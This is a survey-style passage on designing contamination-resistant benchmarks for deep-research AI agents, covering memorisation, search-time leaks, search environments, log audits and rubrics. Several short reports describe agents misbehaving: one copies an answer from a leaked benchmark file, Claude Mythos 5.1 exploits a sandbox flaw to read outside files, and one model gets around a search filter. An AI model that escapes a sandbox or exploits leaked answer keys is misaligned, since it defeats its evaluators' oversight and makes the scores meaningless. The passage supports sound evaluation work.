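Old knowledge can help even if the model fails the closed-book run. A model that has narrowed the answer down to five candidates may guess wrong without tools, then find the right one quickly once it can search. He et al. saw signs of this in Gemini-3.0-Pro, which switched to a new angle 1.22 times per claim on the contaminated claims and 1.54 times on the others.

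*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for an agent's habit of guessing an answer from memory and using search mainly to confirm it. Its evidence comes from three experiments on BrowseComp (OpenAI's set of hard web-search questions) and related tests.

The first was a closed-book run with four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once without searching. Allowing four attempts is generous, but BrowseComp is meant to test search.

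In the second experiment, agents searched a fixed collection from which the experimenters had removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. MiniMax fell to 8.0%, and the average for six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. An agent that relied only on its memory would have kept its correct guesses. These agents seem to have dropped them when they found no confirmation, or followed the misleading documents. A careful researcher should sometimes drop an unsupported answer too, so the lower scores don't necessarily reflect poor research.

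Tracing the searches gives more direct evidence. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document it found. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a model retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used that evidence less than a third of the time.

Checking a hunch is a reasonable way to research, and people do it too, but it means a benchmark score mixes how much a model knows with how well it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* tries to separate the two with 335 new questions, each with at least one clue from the previous 90 days. The question writers avoided famous events, which can get into a model quickly through post-training. Reviewers then looked for older pages that gave the same information as the recent clues, and discarded a question if they found substitutes for all of them. This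 review is slow, but it tests whether answering the question requires the new material, which a clue's date alone can't show.

Without search, all the models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but beat five of the others on the new questions.

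### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A common and easier check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does worse on the newer questions, people conclude that it had memorised some of the older ones. If its score stays level, they conclude the benchmark is uncontaminated.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) showed that a score that stays level across a model's cutoff proves very little. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions from maths and physics papers that appeared over 26 months, then put the questions to eight models with different cutoffs. Scores rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

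Then they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection. This time, scores fell after the cutoff for all three models they tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 points according to the model grader. On a similar set of maths papers, three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The sources were the same age in both formats, so the difference must have come from how the questions were written.

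The same thing happened with the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, where scores are known to drop clearly on problems published after a model's training cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a model reword the problems so that the same code would still solve them, and the clear drop disappeared. Rewording had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about news events, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99.

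To see why, Zhang, Dev and colleagues studied OLMo2-7B, a model whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. They used influence functions to estimate which training documents contributed most to each answer. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the model-written questions. Since the model had trained on all 40 papers, a flat line on questions like these doesn't prove that a model never saw the source.

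Rewording questions may well stop a model from reciting an abstract, but the experiment doesn't establish that it eliminates contamination. The model-written questions also required several steps of reasoning, where a memorised abstract would help less anyway, and the experiment can't fully separate this effect from that of rewording. A drop in scores on newer questions is ambiguous too, because those questions may be harder.

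Comparing two models with different cutoffs on the same questions controls for question difficulty. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for forecasting questions that resolved in late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so general forecasting skill doesn't explain its lead on the earlier ones. A builder with several models can run this comparison at no extra cost.

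### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

New questions are scarce, so it would be convenient to use old ones and tell the model to ignore what it has learned since. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) starts from one such prompt, which tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later.

The prompt comes from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well it works. When a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president was, the models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 19.2% when the later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. Models tended to answer 2021 because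 their training data covered the pandemic, even though the question didn't mention it.

Later knowledge can influence the answers to most research questions indirectly. For example, a model asked to weigh the evidence as of last year can avoid naming a trial from this year and still favour the conclusion that trial reached.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured how much nine models rely on old knowledge, using 477 forecasting questions. Models do much better on events from before their cutoffs because their training data can include the outcomes. Telling them to ignore later knowledge removed 48% of this advantage overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Knowledge of heavily reported events seems to be the hardest to suppress.

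Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge from after its pretended cutoff. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning didn't mention anything after that cutoff, yet these models kept a larger advantage on old questions than other models did.

Gao and colleagues had found the opposite, that reasoning models were better at pretending. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of the indirect questions, compared with under 16% for DeepSeek-V3. The two results are compatible if a reasoning model can work out what somebody in 2018 would have said. It could then answer "2020" to the Olympics question, but it still couldn't make a genuine forecast, because the outcome is stored in its weights and it can't remove the outcome's influence. Li and colleagues rejected prompted cutoffs for *BioStudyBench* and waited for new papers instead.

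### A closed-book check on the tutor question

The models that screen the tutor question need training cutoffs before 15 May 2026, the earliest of the three trial dates. If a model had trained on the results, good material would look guessable and the builder would discard it. Gemini 3.8 Flash (cutoff March 2026) and GLM 5.3 (January 2026) both qualify, and neither is in the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GLM is the safer screener for the Sierra Leone result because Google, which makes Gemini, helped run that trial.

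Each screener gets the question exactly as the assistants will see it and answers ten times without tools. It then answers a stricter version, which describes the students, tutor and outcome measure in each trial and asks for a direction and an effect size, ruling out the vague answer that "results were mixed". The stricter version gives more information than the real question, so it probably overstates what a model could guess from the real question.

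The builder compares the answers with the trial reports piece by piece. Before looking at the answers, the builder should set a rule, such as withdrawing credit for anything that either screener gets right in three or more of its ten runs.

| Part of the answer | Likely closed-book result | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Effects depend on the setting and on how much students use the tutor | Easy to write from older research | No credit |
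| Design of the Sierra Leone trial | Possibly known from the registry entry, online since January | No credit |
| Direction of a trial that found a gain | Often guessed | Credit only with the effect size |
| Direction of a trial that found no clear effect | Often missed | Credit if the screeners miss it |
| Effect size | Sometimes close by luck | Credit for the reported figure, not a broad range |
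| Comparison between trials | Easy to write in general terms | Credit only if it names the trials and states the difference |

The builder then gives Astra and Claude the open question without tools and grades their answers against the revised key. If Claude repeatedly gives the correct effect size for Sierra Leone to two decimal places, it has probably trained on the result. If its figures vary, it is more likely to be guessing. Before the assistants take the test, the builder should tighten or remove any parts of the key that still earn either model marks.

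## Controlling what the assistant can find during the test

A closed-book run turns off search, so it can't detect an assistant that finds the answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, were the first to measure this problem systematically. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on three established question sets: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 hard questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). People had uploaded copies of these tests, with the answers, to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. A short program checked every web address the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

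The agents found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2–4% of those in GPQA. In one logged run, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the uploaded answer and chose the uploaded one.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the flagged questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points. Only about 3.4% of the questions were flagged, so this lowers the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5), which matters mainly when two leading systems are nearly tied. The full effect may be larger, since the program looked for copies on only one website. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages from before each benchmark's release, so newer pages on other sites were probably helping too.

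In March 2026, Anthropic reported contamination of this kind in its own BrowseComp tests.

### Three levels of leak

A flagged address doesn't show what the agent learned from the page. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, from June 2026, separates three levels of leak and uses a different detector for each:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include a page connected with the benchmark. The detector compares addresses with a list of dataset hosts, exam-preparation sites and benchmark names.
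- **Question context.** The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides it by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer.** The page has both the question and its answer. A model grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and flags it only if long passages match the question word for word and the correct answer appears with them.

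Only the explicit-answer detector was compared with human judgement. On the benchmark MedQA, people agreed with about 95% of its flags, but they didn't look for leaks it had missed. On the first 160 questions of another benchmark, Medbullets, all its flags were right and it caught 83.3% of the leaks. The 83.3% figure is based on very few cases, because the detector flagged only ten steps in all of Medbullets. The metadata detector is much cruder. Its list covers all of GitHub and any address containing "test" or "question", so it will flag many harmless pages.

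The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent with complete logs, on six medical benchmarks. The shares and the last column below come from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | With a metadata leak | With an explicit answer | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 87.3% | 94.9% |
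| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 40.6% | 73.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 88.9% |

MedMCQA has by far the most leaked answers. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites reproduce. The 100% figure for Humanity's Last Exam is based on only three questions.

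Leak rates also depend on the agent's search tool. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened a page with the question and its answer 60 times, and Step Deep Research did so nine times. Gemini scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

### Why comparing leaked and unleaked questions misleads

The gap between the last two columns measures the effect of the leaks only if the leaked questions were as hard as the others. The June experiment relied on that assumption but didn't test it.

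There are good reasons to doubt that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Agents tend to search longer when a question is hard, so they are more likely to find a leak. On the other hand, the questions that many websites copy may be standard ones that models already know. Suppose that, without leaks, an agent would get 70% of the unleaked questions right but only 40% of the leaked ones, because those are harder. If the leaks raise its accuracy on the harder group to 70%, the two groups score the same, and comparing them hides a 30-point effect.

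Something like this may have happened with GPQA. Han and colleagues found that the agents did no better on the leaked GPQA questions than on the rest. But when the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the leaked questions, one agent's accuracy dropped.

Estimates of the effect of leaks can also be too high. The largest effect reported in the June paper is about 4 points, on Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak, and these can add at most two points. Much of the difference is probably due to chance or to the excluded questions being easier.

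Repeating the same question with the leaking page blocked is a better test because the question's difficulty stays the same. The builder should run the question several times with the page blocked and several times without, since an agent's searches vary from run to run. The builder should block only the leaking page so that the agent can still find other useful evidence.

### Choosing a search environment

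A benchmark builder has four main ways to limit what an assistant can find.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Main cost | How answers still get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web with a blocklist | High | Low, because pages and rankings change | Keeping the list up to date | Copies on unlisted sites |
| Live search with a date limit | Fairly high, but without recent pages | Low, because old pages change too | Checking the content of results | Old pages with new content |
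| Frozen copy of the web | Moderate | High | Collecting and storing many pages | Leaks already in the copy |
| Closed document collection | Low | Highest | Choosing and checking documents | Questions written from the same documents |

A blocklist keeps the most realism, because the assistant still has to deal with the web as it is. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, describe one of the more careful ones. Their benchmark, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026, each based on a Cochrane review, which is a systematic summary of the research on a health question. The assistant has to reach the review's conclusion from other evidence, so the harness removes a search result if:

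- it comes from a site that hosts the reviews;
- its title contains "cochrane" or matches a review's title; or
- its date is later than the review's publication date.

The last rule is meant to catch articles that repeat the review's conclusion. When an assistant opens a page, the harness also blocks text that contains "cochrane" or the review's title.

Jung and colleagues scored answers by F1, which combines the share of an assistant's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's facts that the assistant covers. Restricting search lowered this score by between 0.020 and 0.172, depending on the system. The highest score with restricted search was 0.337 out of 1. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence, because the rules also remove later studies and papers that merely cite a Cochrane review. The restrictions also can't stop a model from using what it memorized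 from the older reviews.

To check the filter, Jung and colleagues read 75 search results and pages that it had blocked and 75 that it had let through. Their published rates imply that five of the blocked items were harmless and two of the others contained a leak. The filter had removed every copy of the reviews in the sample, and the leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review. One model later reached a review by a route the rules didn't cover, and the team had to add a rule. A blocklist needs updates like this for as long as the benchmark is in use.

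### Why date limits leak

A date limit looks simpler. If the answer first appeared in June, the builder can restrict the search engine to pages from before June. Forecasting benchmarks often use this method to reuse questions whose outcomes are already known.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date-filtered search on 393 such questions. For each question, they collected about 100 pages through Google with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

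| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The leaks happened in four ways. Some sites had updated an old page, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others showed links to new stories beside an old article. Some pages carried the wrong date. Less obviously, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 didn't mention a war, so a reader could infer that none had happened.

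The Brier score of a model's forecasts improved from 0.242 with leak-free pages to 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. This difference probably overstates the effect of leaks in an ordinary run, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which Google had returned an answer-revealing page, and gave the model the leaking pages without the harmless ones around them. The leak ratings are also imperfect, as the model agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

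Checking the content of each result helps, but it doesn't stop every leak. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) adds a second filter after a date-limited search. A model reads each result and removes any that mention anything after the cutoff, including planned events and speculation. The filter model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't remove a page just because the page points to the right answer.

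Ma and colleagues then audited 10,000 results that had passed both the date limit and the content check. A stronger model found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in the 1,000 other results they checked. A date limit alone would let many more leaks through.

A small rate per result adds up over a long run. If an assistant reads 50 results, and each independently has a 1.37% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one is

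$$1-(1-0.0137)^{50}\approx 0.50$$

If each result independently had a 1.37% chance of containing a leak, an *OracleProto* run that read its maximum of 20 results would have about a 24% chance of encountering at least one. Real leaks aren't independent, because one question may attract many leaking pages while another attracts none. The more the leaks cluster, the fewer runs they affect. If they were spread as evenly as possible, up to 68.5% of 50-result runs could be affected (50 × 1.37%). The audit also counted any later fact, whether or not it helped with the question, so the chance of finding the answer is lower than the chance of encountering a leak.

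The content filter also discarded most of the search results, keeping only 40–43% in a separate comparison of four models. One of them, GLM-5, scored 45.5 without search, 56.1 with both filters and 72.5 with the date limit alone. Removing the content filter raised each model's score by about 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point range among all 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. Part of that gain must come from leaks, but part may come from legitimate pages that the strict filter had removed. A builder who reports a score from date-limited search should therefore state which filters were used.

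### Frozen copies and closed collections

With a frozen copy, every assistant can read the same version of a page, even months apart. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, built one called RetroSearch for 89 research tasks. A search works in four steps:

1. RetroSearch sends the assistant's query to Google.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and in web archives, and drops any page it doesn't have.
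3. A small model writes a new summary of each stored page, so that the assistant doesn't see Google's current one.
4. The assistant receives the results in Google's usual format and can open the stored pages.

Searching a stored collection of pages feels much like a real search, but the collection has to be large. Bosse and colleagues stored a median of about 10,000 pages per claim-checking task and 111,000 per evidence-gathering task. They generated a wide range of searches in advance without using a research agent, because an agent would have collected the pages that similar agents tend to visit.

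Most of the 11 models tested scored somewhat lower with the frozen copy than on the live web. For example, o3 fell from 0.51 to 0.46. The ranking stayed broadly the same, although Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to tie with o3 for first.

RetroSearch still relies on Google to choose and order the results on the day of the test, so later events can influence which stored pages come first. Gaps in the collection can also make a task impossible if a key page is missing, or too easy if misleading pages are missing. Bosse and colleagues consider missing misleading pages the harder problem to avoid, since there are many more ways to go wrong than to find the right answer.

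Using a frozen copy of the web may also rule out testing the products people use. Bosse and colleagues couldn't connect commercial research assistants to RetroSearch, so they tested those assistants on the live web. They had to leave out roughly one in four tasks because those tasks depend on blocking a page that contains the finished answer.

Frozen copies are still in use. FutureSearch, the company that made RetroSearch, evaluated forecasting agents on 2,386 questions with a frozen collection between June and August 2026.

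*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the search ranking, so the same query returns the same ranked list each time. Its search engine runs on fixed collections, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and another with over 180 million from a crawl in late 2024. Anyone can run it without paying for a search service. Five research systems ranked in nearly the same order on the 2022 collection as they did with commercial search.

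That result probably makes the frozen copy look better than it is. The 1,000 test questions came from real searches in which people had clicked on pages in the same collection, so the builders knew that it contained useful material. Scores on individual questions also varied more than the averages did, especially for how well the citations supported the claims. Neither collection contains anything from 2025 or 2026, which is a simpler problem for a benchmark of new research.

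A closed collection limits the assistant to documents that the builder has chosen. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides one for BrowseComp questions, with human-checked documents that support the answers and others relevant enough to mislead. Because the documents never change, a builder can replace the search engine while keeping the same model. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), the later conference version, GPT-5 reached 70.1% with a better search engine and needed fewer searches.

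The drawback of a closed collection is that the assistant can't find good sources the builder didn't think of and doesn't have to cope with most of the web's clutter. A closed collection can also still contain leaked answers. In the June 2026 experiment, Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, a benchmark made from papers in the PubMed index, it found them for 65 of 100 questions by one count in the paper and 78% by another. Its sources included the papers the questions came from.

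For most report-writing benchmarks, the best compromise is a frozen copy of web pages that excludes any on a blocklist. A run on the live web is also worth doing, particularly for commercial products, but the builder should report the two scores separately.

### Auditing the logs

Whatever the environment, the builder has to check what the assistants read. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of checking because each one misses something. A practical audit has six steps:

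1. **Save everything the assistant received.** This means the queries, result titles, summaries and addresses, and the text of every page it opened. An address alone isn't enough, because the page may change.
2. **Search the addresses** for the benchmark's name and for known hosts of copies.
3. **Search the text** for long passages from the question or the answer key. Shorter matches will mostly be common phrases.
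4. **Have a model grader read the flagged pages**, with the question and answer key beside them, and let a person confirm the serious cases.
5. **Read a random sample of unflagged pages.** Without this step, the builder knows how many flags were right but not how many leaks the detectors missed.
6. **Repeat the affected questions** with the leaking pages blocked, and report the scores from before and after.

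Commercial assistants often supply only a final report and a list of web addresses. The builder can check those pages but can't see results that the assistant read and didn't list. A clean audit of such a product is therefore weaker evidence than a clean audit of an open agent.

For a report question, a number that matches the answer key in the third step is no sign of a leak, because trial reports naturally contain such numbers. A page is more suspicious if it repeats the benchmark's wording or brings together several findings that the assistant was supposed to find separately.

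### What to block for the tutor question

A date limit set at the models' training cutoffs would hide the trials the assistant has to find. The search has to include pages up to at least October 2026, when the last of the three papers appeared. The older DeepResearchGym collections are unsuitable because they also lack these trials.

The builder should make a frozen copy after the October paper's publication and before anyone outside the project sees the question. The copy should contain the trial reports, ordinary coverage of them, older research on tutoring and many loosely related pages, so that finding the trials still takes some work.

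| Page | Decision |
|---|---|
| Trial papers, technical reports and registry entries | Allow |
| Announcements and news stories about one trial | Allow |
| Older studies and reviews of tutoring | Allow |
| Articles that compare the results of two or more of the trials | Block, unless the article is itself one of the trial papers |
| Pages with the benchmark's question or answer key, or about the benchmark | Block |
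| AI-written summaries above the search results | Turn off |

Announcements by a tutor's developer should stay in the search results, even though they may present a result as favorably as possible, because judging such sources is part of the work. A good assistant will look for the full report. The search engine's own summaries must be removed because they could combine the trials before the assistant has read any of them.

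The builder can find the comparison articles by searching the copy for pages that mention at least two of the trials, using terms such as "Khanmigo" and "Sierra Leone". A person should then read the matches, since a page may mention two trials without comparing their results. The exception for trial papers is needed because a later paper may discuss an earlier trial. If the October paper discusses one, the assistant must still be able to read it, and the answer key should give no credit for a comparison that the paper already makes.

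## Writing down what a good answer must contain

The builder must next decide which statements in a report will earn points. If the criteria are vague, text that is merely plausible can earn them. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a passage on small cities that lose workers. If a criterion requires only that the report give reasons for the loss, an assistant can earn the point with invented reasons. A better criterion is that the report attributes the loss to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, which a grader can check without knowing anything about labour markets.

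### Five forms of answer key

The simplest answer key holds one checkable answer and its accepted variants, so that "GaN" and "gallium nitride" count as the same material. It suits questions that ask for a single hard-to-find fact. Scoring is quick, but a right answer shows little about how the assistant reached it.

Some searches have several right answers, and the key is then a complete set. DeepSearchQA, a collection of 900 prompts that ask for exhaustive lists, is one of the tests in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model.) The score should fall both for wrong entries, which lower precision *P*, and for omissions, which lower recall *R*. F1 combines the two:

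$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the key has 10 items and the assistant lists 12, of which 8 are right, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. An assistant could do well on recall alone by listing everything it came across, or on precision alone by naming one item it was sure of. According to Epoch AI, FutureSearch's benchmark with the frozen copy of the web scores answers as right or wrong, or by precision, recall or F1, depending on the task.

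The answer key for a data analysis task usually needs a number with a tolerance. In Chartography, a chart-reading test described in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, experts set a separate range for each chart because some kinds of chart can be read more precisely than others. Li, Du and colleagues allow a margin for values the assistant has to calculate, but not for figures it can copy from a source. The key should also require the direction of the effect and the method, because a number alone can be right by luck. About half of GPT-6 Sol's blind guesses fell inside the published intervals.

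Grading a report that has to reach a conclusion requires a list of claims the report must contain. SciConBench, the benchmark built from Cochrane reviews, uses the individual facts in each expert conclusion as its list. This works well for a short conclusion, but for a long report, an unweighted list counts a minor detail as much as the main finding.

A weighted rubric solves that problem and can also subtract points for errors, so it suits long cited reports and whole research projects. For a project, the builder should also run tests on the files the assistant produced, because a report can describe code that doesn't work. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that scientists wrote from their own research workflows, relies on hidden tests of this kind.

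### Weights and penalties

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, calculate the score of a report as

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion *i*, which is negative if the criterion describes an error. The grader sets $m_i$ to 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Only the positive weights go into the denominator, so a report that meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed errors scores 1.

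Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, which means an answer fails if it misses a positive one or meets a negative one. Criteria with smaller weights are optional.

One task from Sharma and colleagues asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. One criterion gives 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, another gives 3 for mentioning regulation, and a third deducts 4 for sweeping claims without citations. Suppose a report covers the five areas, ignores regulation and makes a few uncited claims. If graders can give half marks, the uncited claims lose 2 points and the report scores (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 0.375, on these criteria. Sharma and colleagues also tried yes-or-no grading, which counts "partly" as "no". This raises the score to 5/8, or 0.625, because a partial error no longer loses points. Removing half marks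 is therefore stricter about content and more lenient about mistakes. A builder who prefers yes-or-no grading should word each penalty so that one clear instance triggers it.

*DRACO* (Zhong et al., 2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses nearly the same formula with yes-or-no verdicts, but limits the result to between 0 and 100%. Its penalties are also far larger. Outside medicine, they typically run from −10 to −25, while dangerous medical advice can lose a report 500 points. The average medical task has 29.3 positive criteria. Even if each carried the maximum weight of 20, a report that met them all would score less than 15% after one 500-point penalty. That seems right for advice that could kill someone, but because scores can't go below zero, a merely poor report can end up with the same score as a dangerous one.

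*DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, which counts every avoided error as a pass. Since 415 of its 3,934 criteria describe errors, a blank answer would pass about a tenth of all the criteria. The weighted formula gives a blank answer zero, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### How three benchmarks wrote their keys

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had people write every task and criterion without language models, because reviewers who start from a model's draft tend to stay close to it. One expert drafted a task and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The experts had strong science or engineering backgrounds, were good at designing tasks and knew the subject, but were not necessarily specialists in it. The 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria took over 2,800 hours of work, or about 28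 hours per task.

They also tested how the wording of criteria affects grading. When a criterion included a few short examples of what would count, agreement between model graders and people rose by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points. Letting a model rewrite a finished key is therefore risky.

For *DRACO*, Perplexity started with 1,000 difficult requests that users had sent to its own research product in September and October 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user had reacted badly to an answer. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and reviewers chose 100. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the answer keys. Drafting a key with a model's help took 45 to 60 minutes, and a second specialist then reviewed the draft.

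Next, Perplexity ran its own product on each task. If the product scored above 90%, the task went back to the first specialist as too easy or too leniently marked. This happened to about 45% of tasks. About another 10% went back after the final review.

Perplexity's own product came first among those it tested. The 90% rule probably lowered that product's score relative to the others, since it removed easy points only where Perplexity's product could earn them. But Perplexity also chose the requests and rewrote them in ways that its own usage data linked with successful answers, which may have helped its product. An outsider can't tell which effect was larger. Because of the rule, the absolute scores also depend partly on how hard Perplexity decided to make the keys.

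Li, Du and colleagues took their criteria from published expert reports. They collected 132 openly licensed review articles, and a model turned each one into a task and a list of yes-or-no criteria. The model then graded each article against its list. If the article scored below 90% on either information or analysis, the list probably contained criteria the article didn't support, and the model had to start again. Annotators removed redundant and illogical criteria. Specialists then spent more than 400 hours on review, about three hours per task, and also cut points that were true but not needed to answer the question. The final 9,430 criteria have equal weights and no penalties.

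That method suits a benchmark that regularly needs new questions, because each new review article can supply an answer key. But one web page then contains the whole answer. Li, Du and colleagues could only tell commercial assistants not to open the source article, and some reports cited it anyway.

| | *ResearchRubrics* | *DRACO* | *DeepResearch Bench II* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per task | 26 | 39 | 71 |
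| First draft | People only | Specialist with a model | Model, from an expert article |
| Best score in the paper | 67.7%, Gemini Deep Research | 70.5%, Perplexity Deep Research | 45.4%, OpenAI Deep Research (o3) |
| Date of that score | November 2025 | February 2026 | January 2026 |
| Higher score since | None in the 2026 conference version | 86.4%, Claude Mythos 5, with a different grader | 56.1%, on 130 of the tasks |

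The *ResearchRubrics* scores come from the version that Sharma and colleagues first posted in November 2025, so the products they measure are now more than a year old. The 56.1% figure comes from the undated leaderboard page for Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, which uses 9,287 criteria.

The apparent progress on *DRACO* is harder to interpret. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% in Anthropic's own test and 58.8% in one by the company OpenRouter, which used a different model as the grader. Perplexity's original grader, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so nobody can compare a new system's score directly with those in the paper. In Anthropic's *DRACO* results, the rise from 77.7% for Opus 4.7 to 86.4% for Mythos 5 probably reflects real improvement. Mythos 5.1 has since beaten Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, so current models may well score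 higher on *DRACO*.

The scores in the three columns are not comparable. *DeepResearch Bench II* has the lowest scores partly because an assistant must find the specific facts that one group of authors chose to include.

### Keeping the key out of the question

A question can reveal part of its own answer. One *DRACO* request about industrial automation asked, among other things, which projects the "major players" had won. The rewritten task names Siemens and ABB as the companies, so an assistant no longer has to work out who the major players are. It also names two developments in Saudi Arabia as the places to look and asks for exactly four lessons for a sales representative. Zhong and colleagues added such details so that different experts would agree on what a good answer is, and they acknowledge the risk of specifying too much.

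A neutral wording of the tutor question is "What do the randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show about learning?" "How much do AI tutors improve learning?" assumes a gain, and "Why do the three trials disagree?" reveals how many trials there are and that their results conflict. The instructions also shouldn't ask for "the five main findings", because an assistant that has found only four could use the number to look for a fifth, or invent one.

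People who have just written a key tend to reuse its vocabulary in the question. Someone who hasn't seen the key should therefore reword the question. The builder can then give both wordings to a model without tools and ask it to predict the direction of the results and the number of points in the key. If the predictions are clearly more accurate with one wording, that wording contains a hint.

The key should also be stored on a system the assistant can't reach. A hidden folder on the same machine isn't enough. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to stay in) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but in a benchmark one of those files could have been the answer key. The grader should receive the key only after the assistant has submitted its report.

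### Points the question never asked for

A builder who removes every hint can make the opposite mistake and give marks for things the question didn't ask for. Sharma and colleagues include such points on purpose and call them implicit criteria. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment would expect to hear about its side effects. These criteria make up 39% of their key and account for nearly half of the failures in an average task.

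The paper concludes that assistants are bad at inferring what users need, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a category that holds 39% of the criteria would produce a large share of the failures anyway. Some of the failures may also be reasonable choices. The social media task asks for "key domains of society", and an assistant that covers four of them well can lose points for not covering five.

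FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, penalises changes outside the scope of a task, even good ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 lost points on some tasks by making extra improvements, and that adding one sentence telling it to stay within scope recovered most of those points. An experienced engineer might stay within scope without being told, so the penalty does measure something useful, though not the ability to write correct code.

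*DRACO*'s 90% rule carries a related risk, because a specialist who has to make a key harder can add obscure requirements, which will lower the score whether or not they improve the key.

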